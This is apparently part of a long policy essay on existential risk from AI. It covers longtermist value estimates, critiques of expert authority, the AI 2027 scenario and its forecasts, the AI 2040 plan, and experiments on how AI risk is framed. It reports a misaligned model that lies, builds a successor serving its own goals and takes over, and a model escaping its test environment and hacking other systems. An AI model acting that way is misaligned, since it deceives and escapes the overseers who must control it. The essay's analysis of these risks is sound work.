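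The gain is still large by ordinary standards. Cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth 1% of a century, or a year of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad rejects only the claim that prevention has astronomical value, and accepts that some measures may be worthwhile for people alive today.

He also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only slightly more, about 0.56 of a century.

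The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay constant. Carl Sagan, Ord and others have suggested that humanity is in a dangerous period, with powerful technology and little experience of controlling it, and that the risk will fall if we get through. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth, with the risk at 20% per century until the dangerous period ends:

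| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Prevention is enormously valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to stay alive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die during the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

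Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a safer future. A disaster on one planet could not kill people on many others, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee trouble. Thorstad doubts that space settlement would help soon enough. Colonies on Mars would protect people from an asteroid, but he sees little reason to think they would stop a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread disease. He also doubts that humanity will become wise enough, quickly enough, to reduce the risk as much as needed. But he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because many of the people who worry most about AI expect it to transform everything else.

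Longtermists don't need to be sure that the danger will end. A 10% chance that it lasts only two centuries, with risk then falling to 0.01% per century, is enough by itself to make the 10% cut worth 16 centuries. Thorstad's result therefore doesn't refute longtermism, but a longtermist who quotes a high risk for this century also has to explain why later centuries will be much safer. A minister who relies on Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't have to answer that question.

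### Who decides which risks to take

In all of these calculations, a few specialists choose the values and probabilities. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field, first circulated in December 2021, is partly about who those specialists are. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from a few very rich donors. Their moral assumptions are unusual even among philosophers. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

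These assumptions can affect policy. If an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to develop advanced technology, then a peaceful, fair society that stopped inventing things and lasted a billion years would count as one, alongside extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find that strange. They also suspect that this definition leads researchers to favour making dangerous technologies safe over not building them. Their example is *The Precipice*, in which Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk but recommends research on making it safe rather than halting its development.

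Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish their paper and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. Her account gives one side, but it suggests that agreement within the field may partly reflect what people feel safe saying.

Cremer and Kemp's most serious warning is about emergency powers. Governments often use a threat to escape normal legal limits, and no threat sounds greater than extinction. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war left the US president with sole power to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

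They worry that existential risk researchers have already suggested comparable measures. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered how civilisation could survive if some future invention let almost anyone destroy it. His answer included worldwide surveillance, with every person wearing a camera and microphone, and police who could intervene before a crime. The case was hypothetical, but the published paper listed such surveillance among its policy implications.

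Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of how bad they would be, and to state their moral assumptions openly. They would also put proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect such groups to make fewer mistakes than a narrow set of experts, and to refuse extreme sacrifices for a distant utopia.

Bostrom had also warned in 2013 that speculation about risks could be used to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He thought most people would support reducing existential risk after informed discussion, which a citizens' assembly could test. A common objection to Cremer and Kemp is that public control over research money would leave unfamiliar subjects underfunded, because the public can't ask for work on a danger it has never heard of. This is a good reason to let scientists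 explore strange possibilities freely, but a much weaker reason to let them set policy, which affects people who never agreed to their assumptions.

Cremer and Kemp's historical examples involve terrorism and nuclear weapons, so they show how governments use fear in general, but not that warnings from existential risk researchers have led to repression. The danger of repression also depends on what a campaigner asks for. Vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater testing give a government little new power over its citizens, while constant surveillance or emergency control of AI companies would give it a lot. A legislature asked to approve either of those powers should demand a time limit and independent oversight, however many future lives its supporters say it would save.

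## AI 2027: a month-by-month story written as a forecast

A minister may know the odds of a disaster and the value of preventing it without knowing what it would look like as it arrived, or which decisions would matter. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to show this for AI in *AI 2027*, a story that begins in mid-2025 and follows events almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasts at OpenAI until 2024, when he left partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging.

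### A race with two endings

Most of the story takes place at OpenBrain, an invented American company that wants AI to do its AI research. In 2025 AI agents are unreliable and expensive. OpenBrain then trains better ones (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on), and progress speeds up because each helps build the next. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the theft keeps DeepCent, the main Chinese company, close behind. The US government sees how useful AI could be in cyberwarfare and begins to treat the American companies like defence contractors.

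The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. But Agent-4 has made the company's research about 50 times faster, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor is so helpful and persuasive that the government lets it build factories and robots. It strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that both governments take for a peace treaty. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the successor kills humanity with biological weapons.

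In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and shuts it down when they confirm it has been lying. OpenBrain then builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives and stays under human control, but the few executives and officials who control it have enormous power. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanently dismal future, so this ending might qualify too if the group ruled badly and never gave up its power.

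The race ending includes a step for each of the four requirements that Vermeer's team at RAND identified for an AI trying to wipe out humanity. For example, the AI attacks only after robots can maintain its computers, so it can keep running without people.

### How the authors built it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They wrote the race ending first, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They extrapolated existing trends where they could, and more than 100 people gave them feedback.

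AI 2027 also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame in which each player takes a role, such as a president or a chief executive, and pursues that person's interests. This helps with a common fault in invented futures, where characters do whatever the plot needs. A wargame can also present a scenario to officials, as Dark Winter did with a simulated smallpox attack. A player who has to decide what to do about Agent-4, with a rival two months behind, feels a pressure that a reader can only imagine. But the organisers choose the roles and the rules, so a dramatic result in a game is not evidence that the same outcome is likely in reality.

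The team published separate forecasts to support the story. The timelines forecast estimated when AI would match the best human programmers, and the takeoff forecast estimated how quickly AI would progress from there to superintelligence. For takeoff, they estimated how long each step would take human researchers and divided by how much AI would speed up the work. With invented figures, a step that would take people ten years takes one year if AI makes research ten times faster. If that step raises the speed-up to 50, another ten-year step takes about ten weeks. The result depends heavily on the speed-up, which nobody can measure for systems that do not exist yet.

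### What the date meant

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the breakthrough, but they did not think it more likely than not to come by the end of that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, yet the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is only 25%. The median, the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2029.

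By the time the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his colleagues' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI develops faster in it than in about four out of five futures the team considered possible. Alexander admitted the team had kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change".

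Leaving the title unchanged caused more annoyance later. In November 2025 the authors added a note to their website explaining the difference between the most likely year and the median. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had moved his forecast later, but the headline made a routine revision sound like a delay to a scheduled event. A title without a year might have attracted less attention, but it would have been much easier to defend.

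### Why a detailed story feels likely

Every detail makes a story less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

People tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The longer story cannot be more likely than the shorter one, but the group that read it gave estimates more than three times as high on average.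 The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to picture.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, concedes that writers who work out a future in great detail may come to overestimate its likelihood too.

However, the 11% applies to one exact path, and many of the details make no difference to the outcome. If China never stole OpenBrain's model, AI could still automate research and escape control. If only four of the ten steps were essential, the chance would be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. Readers have to work out which steps are essential, and a story makes this difficult because it presents essential and incidental events in the same confident tone. The AI Futures Project also accepts this and recommends footnotes and supplements, though a busy official is unlikely to read them.

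### Testing a policy by writing the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend concreteness by saying that writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they had missed, and that specific predictions let other people check later who was right. They point to a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he foresaw American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened by 2025. His record is impressive, but it is based largely on one document, which people might have forgotten if its predictions had been wrong.

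The group has since proposed using stories to test policies. In "scenario scrutiny", supporters of a policy try to write a plausible future in which it makes things better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. The call to "beat China" to human-level AI, for example, omits what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps a year. A proposal for an international treaty may assume that no country will look for a way to cheat.

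The best example is the group's own plan for the United States and China to agree to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. When they wrote this down, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real-world priorities as well.

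The method can also mislead. The AI Futures Project uses it to criticise laws that would make AI companies pay for the damage they cause, because the threat of a lawsuit would do little when OpenBrain has to choose between a dangerous model and losing the race. Senator Josh Hawley was pressing for that kind of liability in September 2026, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Such laws look much better if the main danger is a criminal using AI to attack a water company, with the courts still working afterwards. The group admits that a policy can fail in one scenario and be worthwhile in another, and wants people to argue openly about which scenario they have in mind. It also advises giving officials a short list of the main ideas, since a long story takes time to read, and says that even a one-page scenario is better than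 none.

### The timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines forecast. The forecast relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of how long a programming task AI could complete. The length had been doubling every few months. The authors gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the time for an endless series of doublings is:

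6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

On this curve, AI can complete tasks of unlimited length after five years, whether it starts with tasks that take a minute or an hour. Titotal objected that the result depended far more on the curve's assumed shape than on what AI could do at the time, and that the authors had not justified that shape well. They had also shared a graph that did not match their own model.

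The authors corrected the graph and revised the model, but still thought some acceleration was likely. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards, but it doesn't show how sharply.

By August 2026 the team had largely come to think its original method was weak. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete to show that it could replace human programmers. They added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

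### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who think probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable for policy, published a rival view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, which would give companies and regulators time to learn from failures. They also think people can control a powerful system through audits, monitoring and limits on what it may do, even if its goals are imperfect. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than plan for a single superintelligence.

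Kokotajlo's team replied that the most important part of the story does not depend on hospitals, because it takes place inside a few companies that are eager to use AI in their own research and need nobody's permission. The evidence on this point has moved in their favour, since AI now writes almost all the code at the leading companies. How much this speeds up the work is less certain. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among programmers, though it thinks this result is too low because of who took part. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about four times in April 2026.

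In November 2025 members of both camps published a list of points they agreed on. They thought AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and would stop being one if it reached that point soon. They still disagreed about how soon that would be. An official does not have to settle this to act on the other points they shared, such as the need for AI companies to be more open and for governments to be able to follow what those companies are doing.

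### The authors mark their own forecast

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and that most of the other predictions were on track.

The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's task lengths grew at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace in the underlying model, so the graph's error made this prediction look worse than it was.

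A simple average of the group's 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category and got the lower figure of 65%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflects indirect measures, such as test scores and the construction of data centres. The whole story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the group's own estimate that speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that it had set its starting estimate too high, because METR's first study of programmers had not yet come out, and that the speed-up had risen a good deal during 2025.

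In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The mid-2026 part of the story did less well than the part about coding. The story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and putting heavy resources into them, but the team found no sign that this had happened. If China is not racing as hard as the story assumes, OpenBrain's committee has a weaker reason to take the risk.

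The August update also includes a simple calculation that readers can repeat. Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it, and that this gain doubles every five months. He thought AI could replace human programmers once it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with METR's lowest figure for the current speed-up, 1.04 times, and September 2027 with the Anthropic staff's figure of four times.

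Their final forecasts also draw on a fuller model and on judgement. The table shows when each expects AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools, if development goes as fast as technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
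| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share a model and work together, yet Lifland's cautious date is 40 years after Kokotajlo's. The grades cannot narrow the gap much, because they cover the easy part of the story, and nobody has yet been able to test whether automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year or whether a misaligned system could hide its intentions until it was too late.

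### Who read it

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, which is the best evidence that the story reached a senior official. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names him as a reader. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

Critics of the story took this as proof that it had backfired, since readers can easily see a story in which China steals American AI as a reason to race harder. Others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. His answer shows that he understood the dilemma in the story, but it doesn't show that the story changed what he wanted to do about it.

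Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, has also made its argument about AI building AI to senators in person. In his five-minute testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he based the argument on a real incident and left out OpenBrain.

### A plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes the earlier story as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power" and offers "Plan A" as a better course. It also tells a year-by-year story, but as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived.

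Alexander explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to build a decisive AI with the chips they missed. The countries then raise the permitted level of AI capability together and stop for several years at about the level of the best human experts. They use these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

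A longer delay would bring its own dangers, because treaties tend to collapse, hidden projects would have time to catch up, and ordinary computers would become powerful enough to train dangerous AI. This argument is more careful than a bare call to slow down because it explains the chosen length of the delay.

The politics are much less convincing. The story deliberately assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their interests. This assumption helps show what a wise government should do, but it fails the group's own test for optimistic assumptions. Semafor wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader who admired the detail asked why no president in the story takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course, even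 to an audience that would probably not listen.

The authors moved a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. Semafor asked whether the plan's promise of enormous wealth might persuade people better than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that he was aiming for careful analysis and hoped others would turn it into something more inspiring.

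### Several futures instead of one

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each, rather than depending on a single date. They differ in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one organisation or many control the most advanced AI. CFG took advice from independent experts and had informal contact with the *AI 2027* team. Officials are supposed to try a proposed policy in each future and see where it fails.

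In "Plateau", one of the five scenarios, AI companies run short of good training data and progress levels off by late 2026. That did not happen. A government using all five scenarios could drop this one and keep the other four, while one that had planned only for a plateau would have had to start again. But giving each scenario its own chapter without assigning probabilities can make an unlikely scenario seem as likely as a probable one.

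Britain's Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios for AI in 2030 during 2023 and published them in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. Its next set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026 and carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy. Such a notice lets civil servants discuss an alarming future without committing ministers to the view that it will happen.

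Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington that used two very different futures for work and the economy. The 46 participants, from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international bodies, worked backwards from both futures to find steps worth taking that year in either case. Such steps are easier to agree on because nobody has to accept anyone else's forecast. But this method may leave out a measure that is needed in only one future, such as a system for tracing AI chips, even if everyone dies in that future.

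## Experiments on wording: fear, hope, vividness and near-term harms

Kokotajlo's team explained the danger from AI with a story. Campaigners also have to decide whether to frighten people or give them hope, and whether to talk about extinction or jobs. These are framing choices, which change the emphasis and wording but not the facts. Researchers have begun to test them in experiments, but nearly always on the public rather than on the policymakers who pass laws and fund research.

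### Fear, hope and a single victim

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* reproduces a 1989 list of difficulties in risk communication, which includes the claim that the public "reacts unfavorably to fear". To compare fear with hope, a master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article emphasized the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

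The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave existential risk from AI the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more confidence that regulation would work, which may explain why it did at least as well. This fits the Johns Hopkins advice to always pair a warning with a solution. The student wrote only one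 article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results. The student also described some of the work as exploratory.

Another experiment compared stories about one victim with statistics about many. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short text about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. Every text increased concern, but the stories about one person increased it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the researchers' scale. Readers also found these stories more vivid, which accounted for most of the difference in concern. (A caption in the researchers' summary gives the opposite result for vividness, but it contradicts their text and statistical analysis.)

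Campaigners will find it hard to apply this finding to human extinction, which has no real victims to write about. They can invent one, and the most compelling story in the experiment was about an imaginary victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the others came from news reports. None of the texts described extinction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a story about one person's death helps readers grasp the deaths of eight billion people. A vivid story can also make a danger seem more likely than the evidence justifies, as the experiment about the invasion of Poland showed.

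### Reading about doom and hearing about it

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about AI either with or without words such as "think" and "decide", which critics often say make AI sound human and exaggerate what it can do. The wording made little difference to the readers' opinions.

A further 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in faith in safety testing 37 times better. The result about safety testing is also less secure because the questions before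 and after the reading were different, and no control group answered them without reading the articles.

The result was inconclusive for people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI. The sample may have been too small to detect a change, or alarming articles may make people dislike AI in general without convincing them of the danger that most worries existential risk researchers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a live discussion instead. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey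 before and after the event.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges of probability, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

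| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row depends on two people, so it is very weak evidence that experts found the case unconvincing.

The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The survey at the event asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with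 the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. The event shows that an hour of discussion can move interested newcomers, but not that a ten-minute briefing would move a sceptical minister.

### Jobs and children, or extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend that campaigners talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction. Their suggested reasons are that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain the public's response to AI.

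They did test which messages people preferred. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans a selection from 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last.

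These results support only part of the advice. Messages about mental health also did poorly, mainly because of one about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was neutral. The test did not include relationships as a separate theme, so the advice about them depends mostly on an earlier survey in which 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Messages about jobs did well, but people in focus groups rarely saw their worries about work as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

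A forced choice also measures only which message people prefer. The least preferred message may still change minds, as the frightening article did in the Oxford experiment. A campaign competing for a few seconds of attention would probably do better with a message about jobs, but someone who already has a reader's attention doesn't need to avoid the topic of extinction.

It is also unclear whether a campaign about jobs would make extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over present harms will lead to independent audits and compulsory testing before release, which could also catch systems that are more dangerous. They admit that governments might stop at limited measures, such as age limits for chatbots. A retraining scheme would satisfy many people who fear for their jobs but would do nothing to prevent loss of control.

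It may be possible to combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script. The polling firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to a real incident, and only then raising catastrophe and proposing regulations.

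In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The anthrax letters of 2001 had a similar effect on Congress after years of warnings.

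The firm published no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The firm itself said the opposing script it tested was full of weak arguments, and real opponents would probably write a better one.

The July groups also supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want only those policies have little need to convince the public that AI could cause extinction. But a ten-year delay to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project wants, would be much harder to justify by pointing to data centres and lost jobs.

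### The distraction objection

Some critics object to extinction warnings even if the warnings persuade people. Lennard's article in The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), appeared on 14 September, days after Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for AI development to slow down. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

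The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised raised a similar objection in 2023, and some legislators share it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though one of its committees accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

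Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. Participants in the third gave all three ratings.

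The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. Whichever headlines people saw, they considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

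In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some chance findings were likely, and after they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard of significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not find the same effect. A small distraction effect remains possible, but these experiments give little reason to expect one among the public.

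These experiments cannot show what happens to a politician's agenda. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a legislature's time is limited, so a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on facial recognition. Lennard's complaint is mainly about what powerful people choose to deal with, which a survey of newspaper readers cannot measure.

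AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of existential risk. This is good evidence that the warnings reached her. Showing that they distracted officials would also require evidence that officials then spent less time or money on present harms than they otherwise would have.

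*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, by Daniel Schiff, compared what the American public and federal policymakers were discussing over time. It found some statistical evidence that policymakers' attention to AI tended to follow the public's, but only when people talked about AI's economic side, not its ethical implications. This is a better argument for talking about jobs than the ranking of 18 messages, because it concerns what policymakers did. It doesn't show whether talk of extinction pushes other subjects aside.

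### Emails to legislators

Experiments on policymakers are rare, and even opinion surveys of them are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers about AI, which covered 690 local officials.

In the most relevant experiment, run in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some messages told a story, some offered expert information, and the control messages gave only the think tank's background. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. They then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

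Compared with the control messages, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The paper treats the two as equally effective. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about competition. Offices responded more if their state's legislature had more resources or if the state had less experience with AI policy.

These are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 3% of offices had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4%. A click may also come from an assistant, and it is weak evidence of how the legislator would vote. One of the stories was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Neither involves extinction,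 and a legislator can understand either without accepting a forecast.

Email experiments on other subjects suggest that legislators respond differently to the same message. The public health researcher Jonathan Purtle and his colleagues emailed state legislators about childhood trauma. Including local economic data made Democrats more likely to open the emails, but not Republicans, according to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022). Penn State researchers studied emails on topics such as substance use, and personal stories may help, according to Brennen's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (2025). This fits the experiment on single victims, but researchers can more easily find a real person to write about when the subject is addiction than when it is existential risk.

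None of these experiments tested how legislators respond to a warning of human extinction. A campaign group could test this cheaply by emailing some offices about extinction and others about present harms, then comparing how many agreed to meet. For now, most of the evidence comes from people who have briefed legislators, such as García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

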